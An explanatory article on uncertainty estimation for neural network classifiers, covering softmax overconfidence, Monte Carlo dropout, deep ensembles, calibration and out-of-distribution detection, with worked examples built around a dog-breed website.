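# Why uncertainty estimates matter for neural networks

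## What a classifier's answer leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train it, engineers collect examples whose correct answers people already know, and a computer changes the weights step by step until the network's answers come close to the correct ones. A classifier is a network whose answer is one item from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant". It returns an item from the list for every input, including inputs that have nothing to do with the list. Users therefore need a number for how far to rely on each answer, and uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to provide it.

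Yarin Gal, then a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, illustrated the problem in a July 2015 blog post with a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a photo of an ostrich (Gal, 2015). In a lecture he gave in 2015 and 2016, a model trained on pictures of dog breeds must name a breed for a photo of a cat. Gal wrote in *Talks* that the model should return a prediction with "very low confidence". *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of his 2016 thesis, presents the model as a website where people upload pictures of their pets. Gal suggested that the site could still name a breed for the cat, as long as it added that the photo lies outside its training data.

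### From a photograph to a score

Suppose the site covers only three breeds. Its training data are a few thousand photographs of beagles, poodles and huskies, each with the breed's name attached, and the three breeds are its classes. For a new photograph the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into scores between 0 and 1:

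$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)}$$

A picture of a beagle might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for beagle, poodle and husky. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by that total gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the site prints "beagle, 94%".

The three scores sum to 1 because the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all three. That sum includes only beagles, poodles and huskies, so the formula can't give a score to anything else. Now a visitor uploads a picture of a cat. It fits every breed worse than the beagle picture did, and the logits are 1, −2 and −3, each three lower than before. Lowering every logit by the same amount shrinks every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The scores are again 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the site prints "beagle, 94%" for the cat.

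These numbers are invented, but *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of a bird. The image may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, so "cat" gets most of the score.

People easily read a softmax score as the model's confidence that its answer is right. Gal calls this reading erroneous in his thesis chapter, for a reason beyond the cancelled factor. Training produces one set of weights, and so one function, but many other settings of the weights would fit the same photographs about equally well and give different answers on inputs far from them. Gal drew an idealised case with two classes and a point far from the training data, where the trained function gives class 1 a score of 1. In the blog post, he calculated that averaging the softmax scores over the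 whole range of plausible functions gives 0.5 at that point. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the range of plausible functions is available. It shows that the single score leaves out how much the answer depends on the particular function that training happened to produce.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Noise or ambiguity in the data causes data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin for a dice player. Someone who has rolled a fair die ten thousand times predicts the next roll no better than someone who has rolled it ten times. On the dog site, data uncertainty arises when a blurred photo could show either of two similar breeds, or when owners entered the wrong breed for their dogs.

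Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited training data. A person who has tossed a bent coin three times does not know how often it lands heads, but could estimate this closely after a few thousand more tosses. The dog site also has too little data when a breed has only four training photographs, or when it has to classify the cat. Gal included uncertainty about both the model's weights and its structure.

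The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Collecting more photographs of the rare breed reduces model uncertainty, but it doesn't make a blurred picture less ambiguous. A sharper camera would, which is why Gal avoided the common labels "reducible" and "irreducible". *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that adding a new feature to the input can lower data uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even the uncertainty in a coin toss changes category with the analysis, since an observer with full knowledge of the coin's physical state could predict the result better than chance.

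Researchers dispute whether two categories of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, are enough. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trace the pair's popularity in machine learning largely to Gal and his co-authors, and find that each term has been used for several different mathematical quantities. "Epistemic", for example, has meant both the uncertainty that unlimited further data would remove and the spread of the model's parameters, although the second does not necessarily track the first.

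Suppose only two candidate models remain, each entirely certain, and they give opposite answers. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, notes that model uncertainty is then very high if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how far the set of candidates has shrunk. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither noise nor removable by any amount of data of the kind the model meets in use, although a single observation of another kind removes it. The dog site is in a similar position, since a million more dog photographs would still give it no example of a cat. A published figure for "model uncertainty" therefore measures only what its formula computes, and its usefulness has to be tested.

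Attempts to calculate a neural network's uncertainty are older than today's deep networks. Gal traces the use of probability distributions over a network's weights to work at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987 and 1989. Denker and LeCun continued that work there around 1990 in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, and already distinguished between having too little data and having poor data. They first calculated the range of weights consistent with the training examples, then how much a change in the weights alters the output. This gave them a "best guess" with an "error bar" around it.

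MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier should average its output over the plausible weights, which makes its scores less extreme than those from the single best set of weights. Radford Neal developed this approach in his 1995 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. These methods were hard to work with and often required many more parameters. They never really caught on among deep-learning researchers, and Gal suggested this was because they weren't practical enough. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, to get uncertainty estimates from ordinary networks. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, can also provide these estimates.

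### How to judge an estimate

One test of a classifier's confidence is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities it states and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. The expected calibration error, a common summary, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a network makes 100 predictions with 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, and makes 100 more with 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

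Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer network on the same set of images. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. These results describe networks as of 2017. They also found that adjusting the confidence with a single number, fitted on examples kept out of training, worked surprisingly well on most datasets.

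However, a network's calibration on pictures of dogs is little evidence of how reliable its scores are on pictures of cats. Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used for the correction and the test come from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution input breaks that assumption because it comes from a different source or class. If visitors upload 1,000 pictures and 30 of them show cats or rabbits, those 30 are out-of-distribution, and the site names a dog breed for each of them. Its scores could still be perfectly calibrated on the other 970. In practice, the boundary is gradual. Gawlikowski and colleagues treat a blurred picture of a dog as an intermediate case, because it comes from a shifted distribution but what the network has learned about dogs still partly applies.

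The usual measure of how well a score separates the 30 from the 970 is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose the positive cases are two cats with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the negative cases are three dogs with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The cat scores higher in five of the six possible cat-dog pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

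The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A method that gave every dog 0.01 and every cat 0.02 would reach an AUROC of 1, but anyone who read those scores as the probability of a wrong breed would greatly underestimate the chance of error on the cats. The order is enough for a user who only needs to pick out the most doubtful pictures, but one who has to weigh a 2% risk of error against the cost of a second opinion needs the scores to be accurate probabilities.

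### What Gal wanted the estimate for

Gal came to deep learning from Gaussian processes, statistical models that return a range around every prediction. Neural networks gave him only the prediction, so he could not tell whether a model was "making sensible predictions or just guessing at random". A doctor who prescribes a drug based on someone's analysis of a patient's record needs to know how sure the analyst is. If software does the analysis and is given a scan unlike any in its training data, it can make an unreasonable suggestion and bias even an expert who reads it. Gal proposes in his thesis chapter that the expert would be able to recognise such cases if the software also reported its confidence.

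When a machine acts directly on a classifier's output, no expert checks it first. Gal gives the example of the first death involving an assisted driving system. He attributes it to a component that failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. He writes that a component that estimated its uncertainty between sky and vehicle could prompt the driver to take over. This is a conjecture about the accident, because the prompt would come only if the estimated uncertainty was high at the moment of the error, and Gal doesn't report measuring it for that component.

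An uncertainty estimate helps a user judge an answer but does not improve it. Gal fitted two models to records of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used both to predict a value far beyond the data. Both predictions were unreasonable, but one came with a wide band of uncertainty, so a user could see that it was unreliable.

Gal and his co-authors claimed five broad uses for such a band. The first is the warning about unfamiliar inputs, which requires the model to be more uncertain about the cat than about the dogs. In 2015 Gal expected the same warning for adversarial inputs, which are images that someone alters to make the model err. He reasoned that such an image lies far from the training data, so model uncertainty "should increase". Gal (2017) was more careful in *Bayesian Deep Learning* and wrote that uncertainty "might even be useful" for identifying an attack.

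Uncertainty estimates can also help diagnose problems with a model. As Gal and Ghahramani tell practitioners in *What my deep model doesn't know*, a model should be certain about things it has had every chance to learn, so high uncertainty on ordinary inputs suggests that there are too few data or that the model is wrong for the task. They also recommend that critical systems pass doubtful cases to a human. A similar approach saves computation by running a simple, fast model on most inputs and a slower, more elaborate one only where the simple model is uncertain.

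Uncertainty can also guide data collection. In active learning, a formula called an acquisition function ranks unlabelled examples by how useful their labels would be, and an expert labels only the top-ranked ones. MacKay derived a criterion for selecting data in 1992. Active learning should save the most money where labels are most expensive, such as when a radiologist must provide them. Gal claims in a thesis chapter that the method can cut the data required "by orders of magnitude", and adds that in robotics, fewer trials would reduce wear on the machine.

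Uncertainty estimates can also help agents that learn by trial and reward, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in an unfamiliar living room. Under a common rule, the agent takes a random action a fixed share of the time, even where it has nothing left to learn. Gal instead uses Thompson sampling, which draws one function at random from the plausible ones and takes the action with the highest value under that function. The agent then varies its behaviour only where the plausible functions disagree. In a small simulation in Gal's blog post, an agent learned much faster with Thompson sampling than with the random rule. Gal notes two weaknesses. An uncertainty estimate that is too low can produce odd behaviour, and the method does not separate uncertainty about the world from uncertainty that arises because the network fits its data poorly.

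## How a network's uncertainty is estimated

In Gal's sketch of a two-class problem, a single function gives a score of 1 far from the training data, while the average over all plausible functions gives 0.5. Most methods of uncertainty estimation use this difference by collecting several functions that fit the training data and checking whether those functions agree on a new input.

With two classes, the softmax score of class 1 depends only on its logit minus the logit of class 2. Suppose four functions fit the training photographs about equally well, but at a point far from those photographs their logit differences are 6, 9, −5 and −2. The scores for class 1 are then 0.998, 1.000, 0.007 and 0.119, which average 0.53. An engineer who trained only the first function would see 0.998.

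The order of the steps matters. Averaging the four differences first gives 2, which the softmax function turns into 0.88, so most of the disagreement disappears. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the methods in use, also notes that averaging logits instead of probabilities changes the result's confidence and calibration.

Bayesian statistics expresses the average over all plausible functions as an integral:

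$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $x$ is the new input, $y$ its class, $D$ the training data and $w$ one complete setting of the network's weights. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ measures how plausible that setting is given the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly except for the simplest networks. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles replace it with an average over a few functions, which they obtain in different ways.

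### Monte Carlo dropout

Engineers use dropout to prevent overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. For every training example, dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on particular combinations of units. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and run the whole network, with its weights scaled to compensate.

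Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on. They run the same input through the trained network $T$ times, with a fresh random choice of units switched off each time. If the network predicts a single number and $\hat{y}_t$ is its output on pass $t$, the prediction is the average of the passes:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t$$

The uncertainty is the variance of the passes plus a constant for noise in the data:

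$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

Suppose the dog site also estimates each dog's weight, and five passes over one photograph give 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 kilograms. Their average is 22 and their variance is 8. If the noise term $\tau^{-1}$ is 1, the total variance is 9, and the site can print "22 kg, give or take 3".

Only the 8 in this sum comes from the passes. Gal and Ghahramani derive the noise term from $\tau = p\,l^2 / (2N\lambda)$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The length-scale $l$ expresses a prior assumption about how quickly the function varies. None of these quantities depends on the photograph being assessed, so the noise term is the same for every photograph, even a blurred one. The procedure is simpler for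 a classifier, where the site averages the softmax scores of the $T$ passes and measures their spread.

The random passes can stand in for plausible functions because each choice of switched-off units defines a complete network. Keeping one choice fixed for all inputs gives one smooth function, as Gal explains on the web page for his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016). Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training, with dropout before every layer of weights, brings this collection of functions as close as it can to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

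They demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits, using a small image network trained with dropout. The network received 12 pictures of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and processed each picture 100 times. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle pictures, the score for 5 could be high in one pass, but across all the passes the scores varied by as much as the full range from 0 to 1. Because the demonstration used only one digit, it does not measure how often a wide spread indicates an error.

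Monte Carlo dropout requires no extra training if the network already uses dropout. Each prediction takes $T$ passes through the network instead of one, although a computer can run them in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

The width of the spread also depends on the network's design. On the Mauna Loa records, uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data in a network of rectified linear units, whose output can rise without limit, but levelled off in a network of tanh units, whose output also levels off. An engineer who wants uncertainty to keep growing with distance therefore has to choose the units accordingly.

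The dropout rate, the share of units switched off, is more contentious. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate without using that data. Gal and Ghahramani had a partial answer, because their tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started training with different uncertainties but finished with almost the same one. Gillis and Trappenberg still list sensitivity to the rate as one of the method's weaknesses, because the rate controls both the protection against overfitting and the size of the reported uncertainty.

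### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors at DeepMind proposed a more direct way to obtain several functions, which is to train several networks. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a training objective that rewards honest probabilities. Statisticians call such an objective a proper scoring rule, and its expected value is best when the network outputs the true probabilities. The usual objective for classifiers already qualifies.
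2. Train $M$ networks of the same design on the whole training set, each with its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples. The recommended $M$ is 5.
3. Average the $M$ predictions: $\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$.

The recipe also includes an optional step, training on copies of the examples altered slightly to raise the network's error. This helped on some datasets, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not always find it necessary.

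Older ensemble methods give each model a different random sample of the training data. Such a sample typically contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on these samples made their networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety by themselves. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that these random choices generally lead training to different solutions, whose predictions for a single input can differ considerably.

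When the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble combines them as

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the networks predict for this particular input, so a blurred photograph can receive a larger value than a sharp one. The second term is the disagreement between the networks.

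Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured how an ensemble's size affects its performance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. A single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%. The negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the correct category gets a lower probability, fell from 0.96 to 0.81 with five networks and 0.79 with ten. Five networks thus gave most of the improvement that ten did on both measures.

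They also compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout by training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on letters. The networks can only answer with a digit, so every answer to a letter is wrong and the scores should be spread over the ten digits. Adding networks to the ensemble increased the spread much faster than adding dropout passes did, and dropout still classified some letters as digits with high confidence. On a mixture of digits and letters, dropout had low accuracy even among its most confident answers.

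The paper that introduced the ensemble method made this comparison, using small networks. In its tests on numerical predictions, the ensemble beat dropout only in its uncertainty estimates. On the Energy dataset, for example, the ensemble had a larger typical error than dropout (2.09 against 1.66) but a better negative log-likelihood (1.38 against 1.99).

Gillis and Trappenberg report an explanation from a 2020 study by Fort and colleagues. Training searches for weights that give a low error, and these weights lie in many regions separated by weights that give a high error. Independently trained networks end up in different regions, but the dropout passes are all variations on one trained network, so they stay near one region. The passes therefore tend to agree too much, particularly on inputs far from the training data.

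It is less obvious why random starting weights should reveal how much the training data leave undecided, because all members of an ensemble learn from the same photographs. Their disagreement can't show how the answer would change with different photographs. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) set out to measure both the effect of the data and the effect of randomness in training. They weighted the training examples at random to imitate a fresh sample, trained an ensemble on each reweighted set, and divided the total disagreement into a part due to each effect.

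Training randomness accounted for most of the disagreement across Jain and Bates's tasks, which would explain why ensembles work well even though they leave out variation in the data. They also proved that the total approaches the Bayesian value as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities. A cat on the dog site has no true probabilities, so the theorem does not cover that case.

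An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as one network. Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes needs twice as many runs per prediction as the ensemble, but only one training run and one stored network. Researchers have tried to reduce the requirements of ensembles by letting the members share most of their weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a drawback of one such method, BatchEnsemble, in which each member slightly adjusts a common set of weights. A 2026 study found that its members behaved almost identically, so sharing weights reduced the disagreement that the method was supposed to measure.

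### Estimates from a single pass

Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty from one run of one network, which suits systems that have to answer quickly. Some fit a range of plausible weights for the last layer only, which takes little computation but treats everything the earlier layers compute as certain. Evidential networks output a distribution over possible sets of scores, and in their basic form they tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Distance-based methods estimate uncertainty from how far a new input is from the training examples in the network's internal representation. Gillis and Trappenberg rate one of these, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with close to the computation of a single network. They caution that the reliability of such estimates depends on the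 network's design and training. Conformal prediction can be added to any of these methods, and converts a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate.

### Dividing the uncertainty into two parts

An ensemble or a series of dropout passes produces a list of predictions, and a user usually wants one number from it. The standard choice is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes:

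$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The unit is the bit. For two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and a prediction of 100/0 has an entropy of 0. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the predictive entropy. It divides exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy of the members}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

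The average entropy is high when the individual members are unsure, and researchers use it to estimate data uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ is the total entropy minus this average. It is zero when all members give the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge, so researchers use it to estimate model uncertainty.

Suppose an ensemble has to decide between beagle and poodle for three photographs, and its averaged prediction is 50/50 each time.

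| Photograph | Half of the members | Other half | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| C | 70/30 | 30/70 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

Photograph A might be too blurred to show whether the dog is a beagle or a poodle. Every member of the ensemble gives the two breeds about equal probability, so training on more photographs of beagles and poodles would not help. On photograph B, every member gives one breed a probability close to 1, but half of them favour beagle and half poodle, so half must be wrong. The training data are evidently consistent with both answers, and labels for more photographs like B could show which is right. Predictive entropy is the same for A and B, so someone who used it to choose photographs for labelling would waste money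 on A.

Photograph C shows a weakness critics have found in mutual information. The members favour opposite breeds, as they do on B, but the mutual information is only 0.12 bits because each member is unsure. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the measure can underestimate model uncertainty in such cases. Some researchers instead compare every pair of members and average the differences. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of members, and one common version of this measure can become extremely large when a single member gives a class a score near zero.

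Both parts are also small when all members give 99/1. That is the right result for a clear picture of a beagle, but for a picture of a cat, every network would have made the same unfounded prediction, and no calculation on their scores could reveal it. Because the networks share their design and training data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

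Averaging over several networks is one response to overconfident scores, and correcting the scores of a single network is another. Guo and colleagues traced the overconfidence of the networks of 2017 to their size and to changes in training techniques, but could not explain why those changes harmed calibration while improving accuracy. Their single-number correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number $c$, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

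$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j / c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k / c)}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together. The beagle picture with logits 4, 1 and 0 had a score of 94% for "beagle", and at a temperature of 2 the score drops to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction never changes the network's answers or its accuracy.

Engineers choose the temperature using labelled examples that they kept out of training. They pick the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. This is the sum of $-\log$ of the score that each correct class received. Suppose ten held-out pictures all have the logits 4, 1 and 0, but only seven show beagles and the other three show huskies. The sum, with natural logarithms, is 12.7 at a temperature of 1 and 9.1 at a temperature of 2. Most of the sum at a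 temperature of 1 comes from the three huskies, to which the network gave a score of less than 2%. Raising the temperature to 2 slightly increases the amount each beagle adds to the sum, but reduces the amount each husky adds by much more.

The logits for the cat picture have the same gaps between them as those for the beagle picture, so the method also lowers the cat's score for "beagle" from 94% to 74%. The site still can't use the score to distinguish the two pictures.

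The data a network receives can also drift away from its training data, as when a camera gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods of estimating uncertainty on the same classification problems, and measured accuracy and calibration as the test data moved further from the training data. Earlier work had proposed many methods, but the team knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison on shifted data.

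Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from this benchmark that deep ensembles deteriorated most slowly as the shift became more severe, and that Monte Carlo dropout generally did worse. They also conclude that even after engineers corrected a network's confidence on familiar data, it could still be confidently wrong on shifted data, and that good calibration on familiar data was a weak predictor of calibration under shift. A hospital that checks its software only on images from the old scanner therefore learns little about how far to rely on the scores for images from the new one.

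Later studies have qualified some of these findings. A 2021 comparison that Gillis and Trappenberg cite found that newer networks, without any correction, are often better calibrated than those that prompted the 2017 research. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, but they report that the ensembles' lead shrinks once each member has been calibrated. Another study they cover achieved much of the same benefit with less computation. They therefore recommend comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation, since five networks have an obvious advantage over one. Their own ratings are rough because they combine results from studies with different networks and datasets, and the main evidence for ranking ensembles above dropout dates from 2019 and 2020.

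Ensembles are less practical for large pretrained models, which learn from a huge general collection of data before engineers adapt them to a task, because even one training run is expensive. Disagreement between the members may also become less informative. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2025 study by Kirsch which found that model uncertainty can collapse in large models. Parts of a large network may already act like an ensemble, so that each member resembles an average of many smaller models. These averages differ little from one another, so several nominally independent members then behave like far fewer. Low mutual information from such an ensemble could mean that the data determine the answer, or only that the members are too alike to disagree.

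## A cat shown to a dog-breed classifier: detecting unfamiliar inputs

The dog site can refuse a photo of a cat only if it computes some number that differs between cats and dogs. The softmax score is the obvious candidate. But in one common kind of network, once an input is far enough from the training data, moving it farther away provably raises the score, although one would expect the score to fall.

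### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network's logits change at a constant rate as the input changes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out what this implies for the softmax score.

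A toy network with two classes and two units is enough to see the effect. Suppose it separates beagles from huskies by a single number $x$, the length of the ears, on a scale where all the training dogs lie between 0 and 4 and the huskies have the shorter ears. Its logits are

$$z_{\text{beagle}} = \max(0,\, x-1), \qquad z_{\text{husky}} = \max(0,\, 3-x)$$

At $x = 2$ both logits are 1, so each breed gets a score of 50%. At $x = 4$ the logits are 3 and 0, so "beagle" gets 95%. Beyond $x = 3$ the husky unit stays off, while the beagle logit rises by 1 for every unit of ear length. A rabbit with ears of length 10 therefore has logits of 9 and 0 and gets a score of 99.99% for "beagle", higher than any dog in the training data.

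Hein and his co-authors proved the same for networks with any number of inputs and units. They multiplied an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear. A straight line can't leave one of these regions and later return to it, so the scaled input must eventually stay in one region for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants, and the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ has the score

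$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(\alpha\,(v_l - v_k)\cdot x + a_l - a_k\big)}$$

Every $(v_l - v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the score approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes share the same $v$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Under this assumption, the result holds for almost every starting input. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. A temperature of 2 lowers the rabbit's score to 98.9%, but a rabbit with ears of length 20 still scores above 99.99% at that temperature.

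The theorem does not cover the cat photo, because a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Every pixel's brightness lies between black and white, so scaling up the pixel values soon produces something that is no longer an image. A photo of a cat uses the same range of values as a photo of a dog.

Hein and colleagues tested images by experiment, multiplying the pixel values of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they forced the scaled pixel values back into the valid range, the digit network still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of the pictures, and the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9%. Networks can therefore be very confident about meaningless input even within the range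 of real images, although the evidence comes from particular networks and not from a proof.

The theorem also depends on the network's design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, keeps the logits within bounds. Confidence then can't approach 1 in the way Hein and colleagues describe.

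On ordinary photographs, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence did fall when the subject was unfamiliar. It averaged 95% on new pictures from the ten categories in its training data, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains other categories of objects. Detectors use such gaps to flag pictures on which confidence falls below a threshold. How many unfamiliar pictures they catch depends on the threshold and on how much the confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap.

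### Setting a threshold

In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) call the usual procedure reject-or-classify. The system computes an uncertainty score for each input, refuses to answer if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise names a class. Engineers commonly set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for familiar images kept out of training. This requires no pictures of cats, but the system will refuse the 5% of dogs with the highest uncertainty.

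The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts as familiar (a "positive") when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower rates are better, and a score with no information would give a rate of 95%.

This measure can look much worse than the AUROC for the same detector. When Hein and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85, yet 78% of the house numbers passed at the 95% threshold. The AUROC summarises all thresholds, including those that reject a large share of the familiar images, which an operator willing to turn away only 5% of dog photos cannot use.

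If 30 of 1,000 uploads show cats or rabbits, the site refuses about 49 of the 970 dogs. With an FPR@95 of 60%, it names a breed for 18 of the 30 other animals and refuses 12, so four in five of its refusals are dogs.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that reject-or-classify is all or nothing. It can reject a dog that the classifier would have named easily, and it accepts or rejects with total confidence even when the score is close to the threshold. They propose adding a class for unfamiliar inputs and relabelling the most uncertain 5% of the held-out images with that class. They then fit a function that converts the uncertainty score into a logit for the new class. A cat might get 10% for "beagle" and 90% for "none of these". They report better results than with reject-or-classify on several ImageNet benchmarks. Their method relies on an existing uncertainty score, so it can do little if cats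 and dogs receive the same scores.

### From softmax scores to distances

In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest detector, which rejects an input if its highest softmax score is low. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors, describes this as the earliest approach and still the most cited. The detector can't separate the beagle with logits 4, 1 and 0 from the cat with logits 1, −2 and −3, because the highest softmax score is 94% for both.

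The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the information that the softmax function cancels. It uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

The result is 4.07 for the beagle and 1.07 for the cat, so a threshold of 3 would separate them. But ordinary training does not guarantee such a difference, because adding 3 to every logit of a training photograph leaves the training error unchanged. Any tendency for cats to get lower logits overall is a by-product of training, so engineers have to check for it.

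Other detectors look at an earlier stage of the computation. The last layer before the logits turns each photograph into a list of numbers called features, and photographs of one breed tend to form a cluster. The Mahalanobis detector, from a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, measures how far a new photograph lies from the nearest cluster:

$$d(x) = \min_{c}\; (e(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

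Here $e(x)$ is the list of features of photograph $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within the classes. The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar photographs vary little. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the average beagle is at (0, 0). A photograph at (2, 0) has a distance of 4/4 = 1, but one at (0, 2) has a distance of 4/0.25 = 16, because beagles hardly ever differ that much from the average in the second feature.

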